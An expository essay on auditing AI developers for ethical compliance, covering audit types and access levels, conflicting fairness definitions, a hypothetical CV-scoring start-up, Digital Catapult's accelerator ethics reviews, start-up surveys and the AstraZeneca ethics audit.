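# Auditing AI Developers for Ethical Compliance: The Practical Obstacles and the Remedies Proposed

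## What an ethics audit of an AI developer is

An ethics audit of an AI developer is a structured check of whether a company that builds AI models or products follows stated moral principles. These may be the company's own or come from an outside body, as with the OECD's principles for AI. Researchers call the practice ethics-based auditing, and *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) describes it as assessing past or present behaviour "for consistency with predefined ethics principles". Advocates hope it will catch harms before they reach the public and give outsiders some reason to trust products they cannot inspect.

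The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts by listening to them. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates the modern financial audit to 1844, when the British Parliament obliged company directors to give investors audited statements. AI auditing borrows from financial auditing, from the safety audit, which grew out of workers' demands for less dangerous workplaces, and from a kind of field experiment in the social sciences. In one such experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented CVs under white-sounding or black-sounding names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. People who audit AI developers have inherited both the accountant's aim of reassuring investors and the researcher's aim of exposing injustice, and these aims sometimes conflict.

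### The parts of an audit

*Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), uses the definition of an audit from ISO, the international standards organisation, as a "systematic and independent process" for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the subject meets the audit criteria. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, breaks the idea into five elements, which are a relationship between three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

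An ethics audit of an AI developer compares evidence about a subject with a set of criteria and reports the result to someone who can act on it. For example, a hypothetical ten-person company called Larkfield makes software that scores CVs, and recruiters interview the applicants with the highest scores. Its website promises hiring that is "fair, transparent and private". The subject of the audit could be the scoring model or the way Larkfield decides what to release. The criteria are the written standard the auditor applies, in this case the website's promises, spelled out. The evidence might consist of test scores, design notes and interviews, and the report could go to the board, a customer or a regulator.

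The last part separates an audit from consulting. ICAEW's *The five elements* lists three parties: the practitioner who gives the conclusion, the party responsible for what is examined, and the users who will rely on the report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. Consulting has no such requirement, because a consultant advises the client and nobody else has to rely on the advice. A company's managers and its board can count as two different parties. At Larkfield, where the two founders are both the managers and the board, an internal report would have no user other than the responsible party.

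In practice, auditing and advising overlap. Financial auditors have sold advice alongside audit opinions since the 1980s, and *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes that auditors help developers design future systems as well as check their claims. The paper acknowledges that people may reasonably doubt such an auditor's independence. An auditor who helps Larkfield redesign its scoring model, for example, will be assessing their own work a year later.

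Testing is narrower than auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may include both. An engineer who swaps the names on a thousand CVs and records how the scores change is running a test. It becomes part of an audit when someone asks whether it was the right test and compares the result with a standard set beforehand.

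A certificate goes further than an audit because it is a public statement that a product has met a set standard. Mökander and colleagues point out that certification needs an agreed standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Larkfield could undergo a good audit that ends in a list of failings and no certificate.

### Who does the audit, and against what standard

Larkfield could give the job to one of its own engineers, which would make it an internal audit, or to an outside body that neither built nor buys the software, which would make it a third-party audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) uses the terms "first party" and "third party" for these, and "second party" for a customer's audit of a supplier.

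The terms for outside auditors are not settled. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor hired by the company "external" and reserve "third-party" for those it did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. The distinction is real, but "independence" is probably a better word for it, meaning freedom from financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias the findings. The independence of an outside firm that depends on one developer's fees is open to question, even if it is called a third party.

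Internal auditors know where to look and can usually get the records, but outsiders seldom see their findings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the public does not regard internal audits as credible or independent. Mökander and colleagues also warn of collusion, and say managers are likely to ignore recommendations that threaten the business when nobody outside is watching. Third-party auditors are more credible, but they see only what the company agrees to show them unless the law gives them a right to more.

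Audits also differ in their criteria. Mökander sorts them into technical audits, which check properties such as accuracy and robustness; legal audits, which check compliance with regulations; and ethics-based audits, which check conduct against voluntary principles that go beyond what the law requires. AstraZeneca, the drug company, commissioned an ethics-based audit in 2021. The categories overlap a good deal. Showing that Larkfield obeys discrimination law requires statistics, and few people would call the software ethical if it broke the law or did not work.

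Still, a system can pass a technical audit and be open to ethical objections. Mökander retells the story of a woman with a competitive CV who could not get a job because recruiters' vetting software had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file. A correct record would have helped everyone involved, including the employer. But a more accurate system would not have resolved the complaint that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, faced in 2020, after investigators revealed that it had collected billions of photographs from social media without people's consent.

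### Governance, model and product

An auditor can examine the company, the model it has trained, or the product people use. Mökander and colleagues base their proposal for auditing large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on these three layers, and argue that auditing any one without the others gives poor assurance. Assurance here means how much confidence a reader is entitled to place in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for it.

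A governance audit examines how the company makes decisions. Mökander and colleagues give it three tasks: to review whether the developer's management structures can catch risks, to document how the model was developed, and to map who is responsible for what when something fails. Of the three types of audit, this one needs the deepest access to the company's premises, documents and staff. The full report goes to managers and directors and usually stays private.

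A model audit takes place after training and before release. The auditor measures general characteristics, for which Mökander and colleagues suggest performance, robustness against unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract personal data, and truthfulness. These measurements predict poorly how a model will behave in a specific setting. One truthfulness test has 817 questions across 38 fields, including healthcare and politics, but a model that does well on it may still mislead people in a specialised field. The auditor needs privileged access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes. The results go to the developer's engineers, who can retrain the model, and to other companies that build on it.

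An application audit examines a product built on a model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, whether that purpose fits what the model's developer intended, and how the product affects people before and after launch. The auditor can do much of this with only the product's outputs and public information. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of the results published. They would assess discrimination mainly in these audits, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction.

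An audit of one layer can miss a fault that only shows up in another. Suppose Larkfield's model scores men and women almost identically, with men ahead by a fraction of a point on average. The model would probably pass a model audit. But if recruiters interview only the top five of four hundred applicants, that fraction may determine who gets an interview, and only an auditor who watches the product in use will notice. A governance auditor would check whether anyone at Larkfield is responsible for hearing about the problem. Mökander and colleagues therefore want the findings at each layer to inform the audits of the others. They leave open who should carry out the audits, and concede that the institutions to support them did not yet exist when they wrote.

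### What the auditor may see

Access, meaning what an auditor may see and use, limits what the auditor can establish. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access with terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs and reads the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also study the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), trace what happens inside the model as it processes an input, and train it further. Grey-box access is partial access to the model's internals. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company developed and deployed the system. Brundage and colleagues also include access to people and meetings, from interviews with board members to casual conversations with employees.

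| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the system treats the cases the auditor tried, such as whether a changed name changes a score | The reasons for the behaviour; rare failures that no test input provoked |
| Model internals | Which mechanisms produce an unwanted behaviour; weaknesses and dormant abilities that ordinary questioning misses | Why the developer chose this data and this design |
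| Documents and logs | Where a fault came from; whether the company followed its own procedures | Whether the released model behaves as the paperwork describes |
| Staff | How procedures work in practice, and who can stop a release | Whatever staff do not know or will not tell |

Cen and Alur describe what each type of document can reveal. Training data may show that some group is missing or over-represented. A description of the training procedure shows what the developer trained the system to aim for. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the procedure earlier might have made the company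 justify the weighting. The model's "skeleton", its architecture without the trained weights, shows how the components fit together. In Larkfield's case, it might reveal that the software sorts candidates into job categories before it scores them, so an error in the sorting would distort every later step.

These documents cannot establish how the finished system behaves, because the same data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Cen and Alur accept that querying a model cannot reveal the developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice.

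They differ more sharply over how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur hold that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The warning seems right wherever the developer can guess what the auditor will ask, although unannounced tests on the live product would reduce much of this risk. For an ethics audit, the developer's documents and staff may matter more than any examination of the model. If Larkfield promised to consult job-seekers before each release, questioning the model would not show whether the company had done so.

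### Why ethical criteria are hard to audit

A financial auditor works from accounting standards that the profession has refined over generations. Auditing accounts still takes judgement, such as deciding what a doubtful debt is worth, but the auditor and the company broadly agree on what the question is. An ethics auditor may have only a sentence on a website to work from. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, so that they allow a reasonably consistent evaluation. Larkfield's promise of fair hiring is relevant and understandable, but it is hardly reliable, because two competent auditors could read it differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

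Principles also conflict. Larkfield promises privacy and so does not ask candidates about their ethnicity, but without that information nobody can easily check whether the software treats ethnic groups alike. Mökander and colleagues describe similar conflicts in language models, where training methods that protect personal data generally reduce accuracy, and filtering out toxic language can suppress writing by or about marginalised groups.

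Fairness is the hardest case, because its definitions can be mathematically incompatible. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A flawless version of Larkfield's software would pass those 80 people. This meets one common definition of fairness, that every qualified candidate gets through. But it fails another, demographic parity, which requires the same selection rate for each group, because the software selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Larkfield could equalize the rates by passing 40 of each, but it would then turn away 10 qualified men and pass 10 unqualified women.

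Better software does not remove the difficulty. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that the software passes a qualified candidate, and *f* the chance that it passes an unqualified one. The group's selection rate is

*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + *q*(*t* − *f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, so that equally qualified people have equal chances, but *q* differs, the selection rates can match only when *t* = *f*. The software is then useless, because it passes unqualified people as often as qualified ones. Counterfactual fairness, one of several other competing definitions, requires that a candidate's result would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. Mökander and colleagues list it and demographic parity as mutually exclusive, and call the choice between definitions a political question.

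Once chosen, a measure may capture only part of what people meant by the principle, and a company that knows the measure can improve its score while neglecting the rest. Mökander and colleagues accept these difficulties but still defend audits. They observe that courts settle disputes about truth every day with workable definitions, and that the public can at least examine a choice that a company makes explicitly. Their defence is reasonable, but it requires a good deal of work from the developer, which has to decide which kind of fairness it means before the auditor can begin.

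### One small company, stage by stage

Under ISO's guidelines, an audit starts with first contact, followed by preparation, evidence gathering, findings, a report and a follow-up. ISO intends the guidelines for organisations of any size and for auditors who work alone or in large teams. Suppose a big employer tells Larkfield it will renew its contract only after an ethics audit.

In their first discussions, the auditor and the company agree on scope and criteria, and the auditor judges whether the audit is feasible. Larkfield has never defined "fair", so the auditor offers to draft a definition for a fee. The founders had budgeted for a few days of one person's time, so they may well choose the cheapest auditor, or a narrow scope that covers one model but not how employers use it.

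Preparation starts with documents. Verma and colleagues write that developers regard record-keeping as optional and time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once. At Larkfield, the engineer who picked the training data has left, and the only record of the choice is a conversation in a chat program. The auditor can report the missing documentation but cannot reconstruct what it would have shown.

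Gathering evidence also depends on other companies. Larkfield built its scoring on a language model it rents from a much larger developer. It can send the model questions, but neither Larkfield nor the auditor can inspect the model's internals. The records of who got interviews belong to the employers, who never asked candidates about their ethnicity. Cen and Alur describe this gap in audits of hiring software, where an auditor may have many applications but too little demographic information for a statistically significant result. The auditor can make up test CVs, but the outcomes can vary greatly depending on how the auditor makes them up.

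The findings then depend on how the auditor defines fairness. With figures like those for the 100 men and 100 women, the software passes under one definition and fails under another. To defend a conclusion, the auditor has to understand the statistics, the employment law and how recruiters behave, and few people know all three well.

The report to the founders recommends that Larkfield collect demographic data with candidates' consent, retrain the model, and drop a feature that customers like. Mökander and colleagues leave it to the developer to act on such recommendations, and Larkfield's next funding round depends on sales. The founders could file the report without acting on it and announce on the website that the company has "completed an independent ethics audit". This would be true, but it would also be ethics washing, which means publicising ethical commitments or audits that change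 little in practice.

By the time of the follow-up, the developer of the rented model has replaced it with a newer version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The auditor would have to test the scoring again, but Larkfield has not budgeted for that.

Larkfield's troubles have three causes, which recur among developers of every size. Too few people combine the technical, legal and ethical knowledge an audit requires. Audits and the repairs they require take money and staff time that developers have assigned to other things. Many business plans also leave out ethics, so nobody in the company has a commercial reason to request an audit or act on its findings.

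## Ethics reviews of AI start-ups at a British accelerator

In 2018 Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre for digital technology, began to review the ethics of AI start-ups in its accelerator, the Machine Intelligence Garage. The accelerator gave start-ups computing power along with business and investment support. Every company that joined from then on also met outside advisers to discuss the ethics of its product. The fullest account is Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020), which is fairly frank about what the companies found difficult, though Digital Catapult has reason to describe its own programme favourably.

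The advisers belonged to an independent ethics committee under Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. Its steering board included a High Court judge, and its advisory group met the companies. One adviser had a doctorate in physical chemistry, a law degree and years of experience with healthcare data. Few people have that mix of knowledge, and by 2020 Digital Catapult was recruiting more committee members to keep up with demand.

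### Seven principles, 79 questions

The committee wrote a framework of seven principles. A company should be clear about the benefits of its product, know and manage the risks, use data responsibly, be worthy of trust, promote diversity and inclusion, communicate openly, and consider its business model. Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* lists 79 questions under these principles. They include whether people can remove themselves from the dataset and from any model the company has trained on it, who is accountable if things go wrong and whether they have the skills for it, and what happens to the data and software if another company buys this one.

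Digital Catapult chose questions because they do not assume a single correct answer, so the same list could serve a company in materials engineering and another in retail. But the questions give two competent reviewers no shared basis for a judgement, so they cannot serve as audit criteria. For example, a founder who says that a buyer would get all the customers' data has answered as fully as one who has drafted a contract to prevent it. Digital Catapult said that the framework was not an audit. It assumed that companies obeyed the law and wanted them to ask what more they could do.

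Two advisers led each consultation at the start of a company's time in the programme. The companies knew from the framework what the discussion would cover, and most meetings ended with concrete next steps. The advisers worked from what the founders told them. Digital Catapult mentions no model tests or inspection of records at this stage, so the advisers had less access than an auditor would want. A few companies went on to a "deep dive" that lasted about a year. By April 2020, more than 35 companies had had a consultation, two had completed a deep dive and six were partway through one.

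### What the advisers met

The most persistent misunderstanding was about data. When the advisers asked about responsible use of data, founders often answered with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. Some said they complied with it, and others said they could skip the topic because they collected no personal data. The advisers had to keep raising the topic because even data that isn't personal can under-represent a group of people or be unsuited to the company's intended task.

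Thinking in legal terms could also lead a company to miss a problem with consent. At one manufacturing site, a start-up's software notified workers when a manager added them to it and asked for their consent. Digital Catapult pointed out that some workers would not feel able to refuse their employer, even though the safeguard would have looked sound on paper.

Some of the companies had fewer than five people. Digital Catapult mentions this only when discussing recruitment, where advertising at university fairs had brought in very similar candidates, but being so small probably made other things harder too. Founders who wanted terms and conditions in plain English learned that they would need a strong legal team to improve on what competitors used. Companies also said they needed to know how to divide the questions among their staff. Someone who can judge whether a dataset is biased may not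 know whether the workplace is inclusive, and nobody had assigned either question to anyone. In a team of four, the person trying to finish the product may well have to answer both.

Many founders worried whether their values would survive new investment. They also wanted to control who used their products, which is difficult when customers connect to a product through their own software. Several did not want to work with certain industries, and the advisers recommended that they publish this position and write it into company policy. A new owner could delete that policy, however, and the advisers then asked what would happen if someone with quite different values bought the company.

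Digital Catapult found nearly all the start-ups willing to take criticism, and some had already turned down projects they thought would lead to unfair outcomes.

### Advice without a verdict

The advisers never passed or failed a company, and they told participants at the start that they would not remove anyone from the programme. Digital Catapult reasoned that whether a company is ethical is seldom a yes-or-no question, and that advisers who do not have to rule on it can have a more candid conversation. It also refused to provide the checklist that companies often asked for, because it feared that founders would do the minimum to earn a stamp of approval and then stop thinking about ethics.

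The argument from candour is strong in this setting because the advisers depended almost entirely on what founders chose to tell them. A founder who might lose computing power over a bad answer would have had a strong reason to withhold it. A pass would also have meant little without agreed criteria.

The drawback was that nobody outside the consultations learned anything about a particular company. A start-up could attend, change nothing and keep its place in the accelerator. The consultations were advice rather than an audit, since no outsider was meant to rely on the findings. This mattered more because the advice did not reliably lead to action.

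The refusal to use a checklist seems harder to defend. Founders may have wanted practical guidance as well as a badge. Digital Catapult acknowledged that some companies needed more help deciding which issues to address first, and that only the deep dives provided it. The programme could have required a few simple steps, such as naming a person responsible for each serious risk and setting a date to review it, without judging anyone's ethics.

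### A year with Loomi

Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) follows one deep dive from beginning to end. The company, Loomi, had about ten staff and made virtual assistants that sorted a user's email and news. In a typical deep dive, the company and the committee spend up to three months on a roadmap, meet every quarter to discuss progress, and finish with a case study.

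Loomi's roadmap had five stages:

- Within a month, write clear policies on users' information and train support staff in data protection.
- Within three months, document the datasets and explore how the product might affect different groups.
- Before a launch or a change of business model, hold a workshop with outsiders, plan for a sale or a failure of the company, and find evidence for the marketing claims.
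- Every six months, repeat the ethics review.
- Within a year, consider working with academic researchers.

This is much closer to what a small company can use than a list of 79 questions. Each task has a time attached, and several produce a document that somebody could check later.

Some of the advice changed the product. Loomi added a "why am I seeing this?" button to its recommendations. When the team examined its training data, it found a problem that was both ethical and technical. The prototype was built on the emails of about 150 people at Enron, the failed energy company, whose corporate jargon was a poor guide to how most people write. Loomi concluded that it needed more informal and personal text.

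The evidence for commercial value is weaker. Digital Catapult reports that more visitors to Loomi's website became customers, but it is unclear whether its figure of 45% is the increase or the new rate. Loomi had changed how it explained its product and says that much else stayed constant, but Digital Catapult accepts that the link is only a correlation. Loomi's accuracy also rose from 60–70% to 98%, largely through a better method of organising knowledge, which a start-up in that business might have adopted anyway.

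Every item on the roadmap was a recommendation, because Digital Catapult did not want to impose duties on teams that were often working above capacity. It says Loomi might still be exploring some of the milestones but does not say which, so a reader cannot tell whether Loomi ever planned for what would happen to its users' data in a sale.

Loomi's chief executive found the deep dive useful in fundraising because investors asked hard questions about privacy and ethics, and the company could say that third parties had examined its work. An investor might easily have taken this as approval, which the programme deliberately never gave.

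### "Limited change"

Digital Catapult later moved away from consultations. *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, its case study on the British government's website, explains that consultations "only create limited change" without longer support. The advisers and founders spent most of the time on the company's background, and they discussed problems but had no guidance on how to solve them.

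This seems to conflict with the earlier account, in which companies left their meetings with concrete steps to take. Both could be true, since a founder can leave with good ideas and not act on them. The background problem was partly due to design. In the deep dives, committee members studied the company and prepared questions beforehand, and an adviser who meets a start-up only once needs that preparation more.

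The replacement programme starts with an "ethics MOT", named after the annual roadworthiness test for British cars, in which a company identifies and ranks its issues. Each workshop then covers one area of ethics and provides a tool for it, which founders discuss with one another in mentoring sessions. The programme answers the earlier requests for help with priorities. It also brings back something like a stamp of approval, because a questionnaire that the company fills in itself produces a label showing the state of its data ethics. Digital Catapult concedes that success depends on how seriously participants take the tools, so the least interested companies probably gain the least.

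Question-based self-assessment has had the same problems elsewhere. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas between January and April 2025. The canvas is a single page of questions in 15 circles. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, first published it in 2017, and it had 3,525 downloads in 2024. Users liked its brevity, and one said that a "playbook" sounded like a lot of reading. Most filled it in together at workshops, where it gave technical staff and managers a common vocabulary. One interviewee said that technical colleagues with no interest in ethics had begun to think about it while analysing data.

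The workshops' later effects were far less certain. Several users said a workshop of one to three hours was too short to decide what to do next. The people who ran the workshops often did not know whether anyone had acted on them, and none of the interviewees described a formal evaluation. However, two users said the exercise had helped to stop a project. One of them and a third user had drawn on the canvas to build their own frameworks with compulsory follow-up. Worth and colleagues conclude that results depend heavily on whether someone with authority and expertise keeps the work going.

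Their sample probably makes the canvas look better than it is. Most of the 22 interviewees were enthusiasts, and seven worked for the Open Data Institute, where two of the researchers also worked part-time. The study also covers organisations of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about start-ups in particular. But if committed users in established organisations struggle to follow up, a founder with four colleagues is unlikely to find it easier.

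### How ethics drops out of a business plan

A start-up's business plan sets out how it will reach its next source of money before the present one runs out. Ethical work costs money now, and any return comes later, if at all. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary CV-scoring company, could spend £20,000 on an audit and repairs that would remove a 5% chance of losing £600,000 in a lawsuit three years from now. The expected saving is 0.05 × £600,000, or £30,000, so the audit looks worthwhile. But if the company has only a 50% chance of lasting three years, the expected saving to the founders falls to 0.5 × £30,000, or £15,000, because they never face the lawsuit if the company fails first. That is less than the £20,000 cost, so they can skip the audit without being careless or malicious. Neither calculation includes the harm to rejected applicants.

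Funding deadlines make this worse. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage AI start-ups in the United States. One had trained a model on varied data so that it would work for more kinds of people. Competitors who used narrower data could report higher accuracy, and the comparison damaged the company's credibility. Another said that reported accuracy had to be in the nineties, whatever it measured. If necessary, the company would count an answer as correct when it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three.

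Many investors lacked the technical knowledge to see why a more careful approach was better, and some judged AI companies by the timetables of ordinary software, but they did not ask these founders to behave badly. One founder recalled venture capitalists at an earlier company who wanted publicity so that they could raise the next round at a higher valuation, when the business needed slow growth. Other founders resisted such pressure by choosing investors who shared their values or by crowdfunding. Winecoff and Watkins note that founders can do this when funding is plentiful. Their interviews cannot establish how common any of this was, but they show that acting ethically can put a company at a disadvantage before it has any customers who might notice.

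British evidence from about the same time is consistent with this. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, collected 54 survey responses from people who work on AI and interviewed six. Of those who answered, 91% called ethical design very important. But when asked which principles their company claimed to follow, they most often named privacy and security (41%), and only 7% named autonomy or solidarity. Respondents found it hard to justify spending time and money on ethics without a clear return, but not on data protection, because the law required it. This may be why the founders at the accelerator kept citing GDPR when asked about ethics.

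The survey also shows that responsibility for ethics was unclear. About a quarter of respondents thought that everyone involved should be responsible for ethical design, and just 13% named the executive team. Fewer than two-thirds were sure that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had time to think about the ethics of their work. One interviewee said of doing the right thing, "we just don't know what that is or how to do ...". Only 6% of respondents, or about three people, had used an external ethics audit.

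These figures are rough. Morley and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, only 15 respondents said they worked at start-ups, and the researchers warn that some people may not have understood the questions. Several of the researchers worked for Digital Catapult and found their start-up interviewees through its accelerator, so the study is a second look at much the same group of companies rather than independent confirmation from a different group.

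### How many start-ups act on their principles

*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports the largest survey of the period, which 225 AI start-ups answered between January and March 2021. It found that 58% had a set of ethical AI principles, or 93 of the 160 companies included in that figure. Because of their principles, 37 companies had turned down business, 33 had stopped using some of their training data and 10 had dismissed an employee.

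More than half of the companies with principles had done at least one of these things. The rest, perhaps as many as four in ten, had done none of them. Some of these companies may still be sincere, since one that makes software for finding faults in steel may never have to choose between its principles and a sale. Still, principles on a website are weak evidence of how a company behaves when following them would lose it money.

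The companies that acted differed from the others mostly in their dealings with outsiders. Start-ups that shared data with a large technology firm were about 23 percentage points more likely than similar start-ups both to have principles and to have turned down business. Start-ups with GDPR experience were more likely to have principles, by a similar margin, and more willing to drop data. Bessen and colleagues suggest that large firms may pass on their own norms or may prefer partners who look safe, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

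The survey has other limits. Only 6% of the companies replied, and those that care about ethics were probably more willing to do so. The researchers adjusted for company age and location, but no adjustment can correct for this difference in willingness. Founders and executives were describing themselves, and they might have made some of the costly decisions even without any principles. No question covered whether an outsider had checked the company. The closest one was about expert advice, which 35% had sought.

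*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a follow-up survey, suggests that little had changed. Of the 4,593 start-ups contacted, 376 replied, and 59% of those had principles. Having a policy was unrelated to later funding, but dropping data or turning down business was associated with more funding. Perhaps investors reward companies that show they are committed to their principles, though a company that investors already like can also better afford to refuse a customer.

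Newer research mostly covers AI companies in general. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found progress. In early studies, many practitioners had never heard of the software toolkits that test for unfairness, but since 2023 researchers have found practitioners using them routinely and adapting them to their own work. Companies also have more formal policies and keep better records.

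More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people whose job includes this work often lack the expertise for it. In one study, practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from the data, but this does not stop the model from picking up the same pattern from other details. In another, they ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked results that made the model look fair. Generative AI has widened the gap in expertise, because a fair paragraph is harder to define than a fair rate of job interviews. Deng and colleagues also say that start-ups are under pressure to survive and have less support than large firms, although that conclusion rests partly on work from 2021.

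Audits are especially hard for small firms to run. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, classes audits, bias tests and ethics training as collective actions that need substantial resources, unlike actions one employee can take alone. Leadership commitment was associated with more of both kinds of action. A founder can be committed from the first day, but finding the staff and money takes longer.

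### Remedies for small firms

A company of five cannot employ its own ethics staff as large technology companies can, but many such companies could share advisers. Morley and several of her co-authors have developed this idea under the name "ethics as a service", by analogy with software that companies rent when they need it. The accelerator, an early trial of the idea, gave start-ups access to lawyers, philosophers and data specialists whom none of them could have hired. Its advisers could use what they had learned at one company to help another.

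The trial also showed the limits of a shared advisory service. Someone inside the company still has to do the work, and a visiting adviser cannot give founders more time for it. Requests for drop-in sessions suggest that companies wanted help when problems arose, which an opening consultation cannot provide. A shared service also has to decide whom it serves. If it exists to help start-ups grow, founders can confide in its advisers, but outsiders have little reason to treat the advisers' involvement as assurance.

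Investors could supply some of the missing pressure, because a start-up that ignores its advisers may still listen to its funders. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reports that 35 investors signed up in November 2023 to a protocol drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs with the US Department of Commerce. One of its pledges, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023), is that start-ups should "audit and test to ensure product safety". This would be a real change if investors refused to fund companies that did not comply. But the commitments were voluntary, and an investor who insists on an audit may lose the deal to a rival who offers the same money without one.

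The survey evidence does not settle whether investors help. Bessen and colleagues say in their summary that start-ups with later-stage institutional funding were more likely to have principles, but in one of their regressions these start-ups were about 25 percentage points less likely to have them. The published version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), omits the claim from its summary. The link between having principles and partnering with large technology companies is more consistent. A condition in a data-sharing agreement may have more influence than an investors' pledge on a small firm that needs someone else's data.

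Tools and training cost less than either. Morley and colleagues found that the gap between what practitioners had and what they wanted was largest for practical resources. For example, 13% had used ethical design specifications and 28% thought they would be helpful, whereas codes of conduct were nearly as common as people wanted them to be. One interviewee said that ethics felt like something extra to do, and Morley and colleagues propose building it into existing work. The project software that programmers already use could prompt them with specific questions at specific stages, making an ethics review as routine as a colleague's check of the code. This would suit a small team and leave a record of answers for a later auditor, but it would not give the team the knowledge to answer well.

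None of these remedies changes Larkfield's calculation very much. Several of the people Morley and colleagues interviewed suggested a more drastic one, which was to make AI companies insure against ethical harms. Morley and colleagues do not say whether this is feasible, and an insurer would struggle to price harms that nobody has yet defined. But a company would have to pay the premium this year, so a founder who could lower it by having an audit would have a reason to include the audit in the business plan.

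## The ethics audit of AstraZeneca

In late 2021 an outside firm audited how well the drug company AstraZeneca was following its own ethical principles for AI. Two Oxford researchers, Mökander and Floridi, watched the company prepare for and undergo the audit. Their paper, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), gives the fullest public account of such an audit at a large company. Floridi is the philosopher who led the ethics committee at the British accelerator.

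AstraZeneca had about 76,000 employees and annual revenue of $26 billion, so it did not lack money as the start-ups did. It uses AI to analyse medical images, sort reports of side effects by severity, and link facts about diseases and drugs in the search for new treatments. The company builds many of these systems itself, which makes it an AI developer, but it sells medicines and uses the AI mostly for its own work.

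### Why the company wanted an audit

AstraZeneca's board published the principles in November 2020, mainly to help employees and partners manage the risks of AI. The company also expected that the principles would strengthen its brand, and that the procedures for following them would help it obey existing laws and prepare for new ones. A compliance document set out more specific commitments for each principle.

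| Principle | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| Private and secure | Use data in ways compatible with its intended use; use systems designed for security |
| Explainable and transparent | Be open about what each system does well and badly; document algorithms |
| Fair | Try to use robust, inclusive datasets; treat people equitably |
| Accountable | Match the amount of oversight to the risk; anticipate and reduce harm |
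| Human-centric and socially beneficial | Keep people in charge of each system and accountable for its benefits |

These commitments are more specific than Larkfield's promise of "fair, transparent and private" hiring, though some are still vague. An auditor can check whether a team documented an algorithm, but it is much harder to show that a team did not try to find inclusive data.

The company also wrote an online guide, the Responsible AI Playbook, and set up an internal service to advise project teams and a board to review high-risk uses of AI. Of these measures, only the audit put an outsider in charge of checking the company's work.

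The audit's stated purpose was to assess how far AstraZeneca had adopted the principles. Mökander and Floridi also noticed other motives. Managers needed to know whether their existing controls still suited a company that was doing more of its research with AI, and an approaching audit gave departments a reason to act. Mökander and Floridi added that a governance initiative can bring the department leading it a wider remit and a bigger budget.

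### What the auditors examined

AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi identify the firm only as "a leading professional services firm" because of a non-disclosure agreement. The audit was for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers, so it gave the public little assurance.

At company level, the auditors assessed whether AstraZeneca's procedures for governing AI were sound and complete, and whether its departments followed them. They also examined selected projects in depth. They interviewed staff and read samples of documents for both parts. They asked teams how they had collected, cleaned and processed their data, and what evidence could show that a system was "fair" or "robust".

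The auditors did not test any models or review source code, datasets or outputs in detail. This surprised some staff, one of whom said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to confidential material and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. But they accept that it cannot verify claims about the effects of AI systems that learn and change over time. For example, such an audit could establish whether a team had a procedure for testing image-reading software on varied patients, but not whether the software missed more tumours in women than in men.

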